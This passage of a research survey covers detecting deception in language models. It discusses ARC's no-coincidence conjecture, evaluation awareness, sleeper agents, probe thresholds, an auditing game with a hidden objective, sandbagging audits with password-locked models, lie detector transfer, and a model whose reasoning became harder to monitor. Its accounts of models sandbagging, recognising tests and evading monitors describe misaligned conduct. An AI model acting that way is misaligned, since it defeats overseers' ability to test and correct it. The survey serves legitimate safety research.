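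In 2025, ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are built from gates whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. A circuit $C$ maps $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits, and it has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros.

This would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random circuit. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs ending in $n$ zeros, and if the circuit behaved like a random permutation, each would have about a $2^{-n}$ chance of giving an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. The probability that none of them does is therefore about

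$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n=10$, the probability is about 1 in $10^{445}$. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

According to the conjecture, there is always a reason, and an efficient program can check it. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time verifier that receives a circuit and an "advice string", and that meets two conditions:

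- For every circuit with property $P$, some advice string of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice string makes it accept.

The second condition allows the verifier some mistakes. If it had to be right about every circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. ARC also chose the property so that sampling would not be enough. In an earlier version, the coincidence was that a circuit always outputs 1, and a verifier could check that well enough by trying a few random inputs.

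The conjecture bears on deception because good behaviour over a huge range of inputs would also be an outrageous coincidence in a network with random weights. If trained networks follow the same principle, their weights contain an explanation for that behaviour. The explanation should be different for an honest model than for one that behaves well because it recognises when it is being trained. ARC wants software to use the explanation, for instance to estimate the risk of rare failures or to notice when a good result comes about for the wrong reason, and doesn't require that people can understand it.

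But the conjecture is only that an explanation exists, and finding it may be infeasible. For an obfuscated circuit, the advice string could contain the original circuit and the random numbers used to obfuscate it. The verifier could repeat the obfuscation, confirm that the result matches, and then check an explanation of the original. Whoever made the obfuscated circuit would already have this advice, but someone who had only the circuit might have no feasible way to find it. So a defender may still need the training history even if the conjecture is true.

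Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, take a first step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They look for random networks that give nearly independent outputs on different inputs, as random reversible circuits do. Under an approximation for wide networks, they show that this happens when the function applied by each unit is nonlinear and averages zero when its input follows a bell curve. With an ordinary ReLU, which doesn't average zero, the network's outputs on different inputs become more alike as layers are added. Subtracting a constant from the ReLU fixes this. In their version of the conjecture, the coincidence is that no input in a chosen set makes all of the network's outputs negative.

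Dunbar and Aaronson argue that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits can be common and we should expect to find them inside AI models. This claim seems too strong, because the conjecture requires an explanation for every circuit with the property. A few contrived circuits with the property but no explanation could refute it while revealing little about ordinary networks. If the conjecture is true, it also has only indirect implications for trained networks, because their weights are not random.

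The conjecture remains open. ARC suspects that if it is true, it probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, although researchers might still find a verifier that appears to work. A follow-up post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, argues that under a plausible extra assumption the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. ARC has said that if the conjecture were refuted, it might lose faith in explaining neural networks and change research direction.

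Meanwhile, ARC has moved to a more concrete goal. *Competing with sampling* describes its work in 2025 as an attempt to understand a network's outputs better than random sampling can. The aim is to calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Such a method might estimate the rate of a rare harmful behaviour that never appeared in testing. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs* gives an efficient method for wide random networks of a simple type, but leaves open whether anything similar works for very deep or narrow ones. Trained networks are harder still. The ARC researcher admits that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

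### A trigger that nobody has to plant

Deceptive behaviour can escape testing without a cipher if the model can recognise tests. With this ability, called evaluation awareness, the absence of a test can serve as a natural trigger for deception. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. These rates count cases where the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested, so they miss any recognition that the model didn't write down.

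A model can recognise a test without being deceptive, but it becomes a problem if the model behaves differently as a result. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test than when they did not.

A rate of 20.6% would still leave testing largely intact. Suppose a model deceives in 1 in 1,000 of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share $r$ of the tests, and does so independently each time, finding one case of deception with 95% confidence takes about

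$$\frac{3000}{1-r}$$

tests. That is 3,000 if the model recognises none of them, about 3,800 if it recognises 20.6%, and 300,000 if it recognises 99%. The observed rate of deception can mislead in the same way. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and deceives in 1% of all tests, its rate in real use could be 10%.

The assumption of independence is optimistic because tests written by the same team may share a giveaway, such as an implausible company name, and a model that learns it could recognise all of them. Tests for deception may also be easier to recognise than other tests, as the Google models' ratings of MASK prompts suggest, because they need a situation that rewards lying. The trigger could then be almost absent from the tests that matter and present in nearly every real conversation. Srivastava's sampling bound becomes a serious limit when testing and use differ in this way.

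Making tests more realistic narrows the gap, and the benefit does not depend on how capable the model is. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between test inputs and real ones, $\varepsilon$ the trigger rate in testing and $\delta$ the rate in use. Then

$$\delta-\varepsilon\le d,$$

because no rule for separating the two kinds of input can do better than their distributions allow. If $d$ is 0.05 and half of real inputs are triggers, at least 45% of test inputs must be triggers too. Developers could approach this by testing on recorded requests from real users. But the bound is much less useful for rare triggers. With the same $d$, a trigger that occurs in 4% of real inputs might never occur in a test.

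Getting $d$ close to zero is also hard when the model being tested is an agent. Testing whether an agent would sabotage a company's server requires a convincing server. The agent could damage a real one, and a simulated one may differ in details that the model notices. Recorded conversations have a related weakness, because once the model being tested answers differently from the original model, someone has to invent the user's next message.

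Developers can also measure test awareness inside the model. They know which inputs are tests, so they can train a probe to separate tests from real use without having to label deception. But the probe might respond to the style of the test prompts even if the model doesn't represent them as tests. To check, researchers could suppress the pattern that the probe detects and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If the model began to deceive, they would have evidence that its good behaviour depended on recognising the test, provided that the intervention hadn't damaged the model. If nothing changed, the model might be honest, or it might represent the same information elsewhere.

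## How detectors have fared on models with known hidden behaviour

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. They usually train an ordinary model to misbehave in a chosen way and call the result a model organism. They can then count how often a detector catches the planted behaviour and how often it raises a false alarm. Researchers often can't be sure whether a model organism believes the opposite of what it says, so some of these scores are less reliable than they look.

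### Sleeper agents

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built the best-known early examples of models with hidden behaviour in 2024 and called them sleeper agents. One of them wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour.

Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a linear probe could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. They trained the probe on the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, so they needed no examples of the misbehaviour. The probe's AUROC was above 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random bad case higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does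 not measure how many false alarms a particular threshold would produce.

None of the theoretical limits made these models' hidden behaviour hard to detect. A tester who thought of changing the year would have found the trigger at once, and nobody had used cryptography to hide it. The probe may also have been responding to an automatic reaction to the trigger, a doubt that Smith and colleagues raise about all such models.

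### A probe and its threshold

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested whether linear probes could detect strategic deception, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a probe on simple factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest. They then averaged the probe's scores over the tokens of each reply and flagged the reply if the average exceeded a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. According to Cooney and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill's team reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at that threshold.

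When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could reproduce this figure only by following the original code where it appears to differ from the paper. The paper describes averaging the token scores in each reply and setting the threshold so that 1% of replies exceed it. The code pooled the scores of all tokens and took the 99th percentile, which gives longer replies more weight. With the threshold set as the paper describes, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies in role-play scenarios, down from 96%.

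This was an ordinary engineering problem, since the activations and the probe were the same and only the threshold had changed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable and that a small change, such as reading a different layer, could greatly alter the recall.

### One model with a hidden objective

Anthropic's auditing game, which Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025, tested human investigators instead of a single detector. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model acquired its hidden objective. The trainers first gave Claude 3.5 Haiku documents about 52 fictional biases of reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was to give recipes higher scores if they included chocolate, even where it didn't belong. They then trained the model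 to exploit 47 of the biases and to give false explanations for doing so. The model came to pursue whatever would supposedly earn high scores from reward models, and it also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using methods that included searching the data and breaking the activations down into simpler features. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, by a team at FAR.AI, cites this failure as evidence against relying on outputs.

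The model put chocolate in recipes no matter who asked for them, so no theorem made that failure inevitable. Wang and colleagues later got detailed confessions from it by training it on unrelated examples of honesty and then asking about its goals. Prompting alone also helped. When they sampled four answers to a prompt that encouraged honesty, at least one was honest about as often as a single answer from the best retrained version. An investigator would still have to recognise which of the four were honest.

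The game included no harmless models, so it could not measure false alarms, and even a team that suspected every model of having a hidden objective would have been right about this one.

### Five models, two of them sandbagging

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) deliberately included harmless models. Sandbagging means concealing an ability by doing badly on tests of it. In the study, led by the UK AI Security Institute, a red team prepared five models. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to work out which were sandbagging, using transcripts, special prompts and probes, and a further 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. The table gives the blue team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

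| Model | What the red team had done | Before training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one unless it saw a password | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Trained the same large Llama to do badly on hacking tasks unless the tool descriptions had unusual indentation | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless; trained to overuse double negatives | 92% | 92% |
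| Maple | Harmless; trained to switch languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless; the 8-billion-parameter Llama with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

To be right, the team had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to a sandbagging model and at most 50% to a harmless one. These rules probably encouraged extreme answers. The team classified one of the five models correctly before training and two with training. Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate, and someone who tossed a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time.

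Cedar and Yew were particularly hard to tell apart because they behaved much alike without the password. Yew was the small Llama, padded to look larger, and Cedar was a large model imitating that same small Llama. The blue team had an unpadded copy of the small Llama for comparison, but it still said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar" and was almost certain, wrongly, that Yew was sandbagging.

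The limit on behavioural testing did apply here. If Cedar's imitation had been perfect, transcripts without the password would have contained no information about whether the large model was hiding anything. The imitation was imperfect, but the team found nothing suspicious in it. Inspecting the weights could have shown that Yew was hiding nothing, since layers that do nothing are easy to recognise.

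Probes did better than transcripts. They gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, and no other model had such consistently high scores. But the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them, and it had several reasons:

- The red team had seen double negatives set off such probes before, which is why it trained Baobab and Oak to use them. They caused many false alarms in the game too.
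- Oak's probe did not give higher scores when the model was sandbagging.
- Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations. This false alarm disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set.

Maple's false alarm was an engineering mistake that was easy to fix. The distrust was harder to resolve, because the team had no verified examples of sandbagging in these models and so could not check what the probes were detecting.

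Training was the most successful method. The team trained a model on one correct solution to a test question, repeated many times, and checked whether its scores on the rest of the test rose. Cedar's rose above even the level that the password unlocked. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak, whose score on hacking tasks would have risen by about 35 percentage points, and did not train Yew at all. Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the team remained suspicious of it. One solution was therefore enough to remove the sandbagging, but a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

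In theory, a malicious developer could block this method with Goldwasser and colleagues' construction for making a network immune to gradient descent, though that would look suspicious. The red team did not try this. It defeated other defences in the game without cryptography, using only imitation and a few odd habits of speech.

### Lies of many kinds

Wang and colleagues compared detection methods in five settings. In two, an unaltered Claude Sonnet 3.7 lied under pressure from its prompt. The other three used models trained to be dishonest: the one with the hidden objective, one that got maths problems wrong unless given a password, and one that obeyed coded instructions while denying it knew of any.

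Simple methods worked best. The researchers showed a model transcripts of its own conversations and asked whether they contained falsehoods, which gave an average AUROC of 0.82. First training the model on unrelated examples of honesty raised this to 0.88. Adding a direction thought to represent honesty to the activations gave only 0.54, and the researchers dropped truth probes after poor early results. The models had learned to lie in particular situations but not to defend those lies when shown them again.

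Most of these detectors also flagged about 5% of replies to ordinary requests. Some of the flagged replies contained real mistakes, so the false-alarm rate was somewhat lower. But if 1 in 10,000 replies were deceptive, as in the earlier example, a detector that flagged 5% of replies would flag about 500 for each deceptive one, even if it missed none. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that most of their detectors would be useful for sorting through old transcripts, but they are not confident.

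The model with coded instructions resembles the one in the theorem about filters that lack a secret key, but its code was a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. Anyone can break this cipher by trying the 25 possible shifts, so cryptographic hardness would not explain a detector's failure on this model.

A detector designed for one kind of lie can do much better than a general one. In the setting where Claude answered multiple-choice questions wrongly because the user seemed to have harmful plans, Wang and colleagues found an internal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responded to correct answers. A detector based on this feature made no mistakes, but it would be useless for lies about the model's goals, which don't come with a list of possible answers.

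Other researchers have studied how well detectors carry over from one kind of lie to another. Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in November 2025, covers prompted and trained lies from four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Cooney and colleagues report that two types of detector did little better than chance in many of its settings. One was the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The other checks for a pattern in how strongly the model favours each answer to 50 unrelated yes/no questions posed after a suspected lie.

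The detectors might have failed because they learned from lies that other models or people had written. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* by collecting about 200,000 examples from open models in 12 settings. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie, using half the kinds of lie for training and the rest for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones, barely better than asking a model without this fine-tuning. More training and more varied data did not close the gap.

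The detectors seem to have learned features of each setting. A detector trained on models that denied being able to read ASCII art also worked on models that deliberately played bad chess, since both involved claiming an inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest another possible reason for some failures. If a star next to an answer leads a model to choose it, the part of the model that later writes the explanation may have no information about the star. The explanation is then false, but the model isn't hiding anything that questioning could reveal.

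Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on the 13 models described earlier, whose written reasoning reveals beliefs they deny. The detectors included a new probe that reads a model's activations when it answers the question "Did you lie?". They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. Random guessing would score 50% on this measure.

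| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 85% | 52% | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 81% | 65% | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 0.62 |

If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 1% on the trained models, a balanced accuracy of 52% would mean that the probe caught only about 5% of the lies. But any detector with an AUROC of 0.75 has a threshold that gives a balanced accuracy of about 65% or more, so the low score partly reflects a threshold that suited ordinary chat and not these models. An investigator could easily adjust the threshold using labelled lies from the model in question, but would not know where to set it without them.

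The detectors also failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues gave unaltered models a prompt with the same secret about the user's gender, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 85%, so the training probably caused its lower score on the trained models. The other two detectors did badly on the prompted models too, so they had trouble with this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it.

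The lack of verified examples explains much of the poor transfer in all this research, because detectors can learn only from lies that researchers can produce. Better engineering may fix other weaknesses. Cooney and colleagues suggest reading several layers at once and training on a wide range of model organisms, which are becoming easier to obtain. AuditBench, a 2026 collection of models trained not to confess their hidden behaviours, covers 14 such behaviours.

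### Whether detection gets harder as models grow

In most experiments on prompted lies, detection improves as models become more capable, although the theorems about weak filters might suggest the opposite. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained a linear probe on each model's activations. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, but were right 70–80% of the time on models with 7 billion parameters or more, and over 90% of the time on a version trained to reason step by step.

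These figures are accuracies, and no threshold was chosen to limit false alarms. A probe with 80% accuracy would flag 20% of the honest arguments if it made mistakes equally often on honest and deceptive ones. Probes may also have done better on larger models partly because they had clearer examples to learn from. When asked to deceive, the smallest Qwen model produced a deceptive argument 66.5% of the time and the largest 79.2%. The researchers filtered out unsuitable arguments, but the remaining examples from the small models may still have been less clear.

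Cooney and colleagues found a similar trend across 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. They tested the three detectors in the table and a fourth, in which GPT-5.5 Pro read each model's reasoning and answer. All four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between detector performance and capability of 0.41 to 0.71 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). Hopkins and colleagues also found that larger models were generally better at recognising lies in their own transcripts, though with exceptions. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 just from being asked, while Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the lie and the wording of the question.

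In most of these comparisons, the detector grew along with the model. A linear probe has one weight for each activation it reads, so a wider network gives it more weights, and the network itself computes the activations. In the tests by Hopkins and colleagues, the larger model was itself the detector. Cooney and colleagues used the same detector, GPT-5.5 Pro, throughout their comparison, but it was probably at least as capable as the models it judged. These results therefore don't contradict the theorems about filters with much less computing power than the model. They are good evidence for reading activations, which lets a small detector use the large model's own computation.

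Boxo and colleagues compared a stronger and a weaker judge on the same arguments, giving both only the text. The stronger judge, GPT-4o, was usually 10 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The gap narrowed for arguments written by reasoning models.

The upward trend may not hold for lies instilled by training. Cooney and colleagues' trained models all had 27 billion parameters and came from two closely related base models, so comparing them could not reveal any effect of size. Wang and colleagues found that a probe like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' did badly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but nobody knows whether this was due to the model's capability or to something else about it.

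A larger model used as a detector may also be untrustworthy itself. FAR.AI trained a model that judged the safety of nearly all transcripts accurately but always approved its own transcripts that helped with biological weapons. It recognised its own transcripts without any label. A linear probe avoids this problem but lacks the broad knowledge that lets a language model judge unfamiliar cases.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

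On the models trained to lie, the detector that read the models' reasoning did much better than the probes, with a balanced accuracy of 82%. However, the way Cooney and colleagues chose their examples favoured this detector, and they had not asked any model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without being caught and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. The model's system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and reports it for most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new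 Astra model*.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged it about half as often for serious misbehaviour. Astra may have been flagged less because it behaved better or because it was harder to monitor, and these explanations are difficult to separate if the monitors relied partly on reading its reasoning. Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to, and those tests don't show that it tries to do so on its own.

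None of the theorems predicts a decline like this. A monitor that reads reasoning works only if the model writes down what matters, and nothing guarantees that it will. Some tasks make it difficult to leave the reasoning out, because a standard network performs a limited number of sequential steps for each token and has to continue a long calculation in the text. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in its reasoning, and infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

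That protection depends on the network's design. Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass activations through the same layers several times, letting them compute more before writing anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until a model's reasoning was completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable. Gizmodo notes that Pachocki had co-authored a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

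OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. Using any such method as a training signal can weaken it, since *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training against a lie detector could teach a model either to be honest or to evade the detector.

### What planted behaviour cannot tell us

Planted deception could be easier or harder to detect than deception that arises unprompted. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to sandbag, so the models did not need to work out a plan, and a monitor had no plan to read. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might reveal this in its reasoning, or it might resist attempts to expose it. Training may also undo a password lock more easily than a goal the model acquired in some other way. Cooney and colleagues' models learned from transcripts produced under secret instructions, and they may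 still work internally much like a model following instructions.

These experiments also cannot show how often models deceive in ordinary use, because the researchers set the proportion of deceptive cases themselves. Taylor and colleagues made two in every five models sandbag, and other researchers often use equal numbers of lies and honest answers.

The experiments were also a limited test of the detectors. Taylor and colleagues' rules forbade the red team to optimise its models against detectors that read activations, and Cooney and colleagues did not train their models against any detector. A large developer trains with far more computing power and data than these red teams had. If monitoring influenced that training, even unintentionally, the resulting model might be harder to catch than any in these experiments.

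Some test cases are closer to deception that arises without anyone planting it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave wrong answers when a user seemed to have harmful plans, though no one had trained it to do so for the experiment. The researchers did, however, prevent it from refusing and keep only the questions it answered wrongly. Some of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, whose training included political censorship, often make false statements about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they know the facts. Researchers can score detectors on these cases because they know the right answers, which they don't for questions about a model's own aims.
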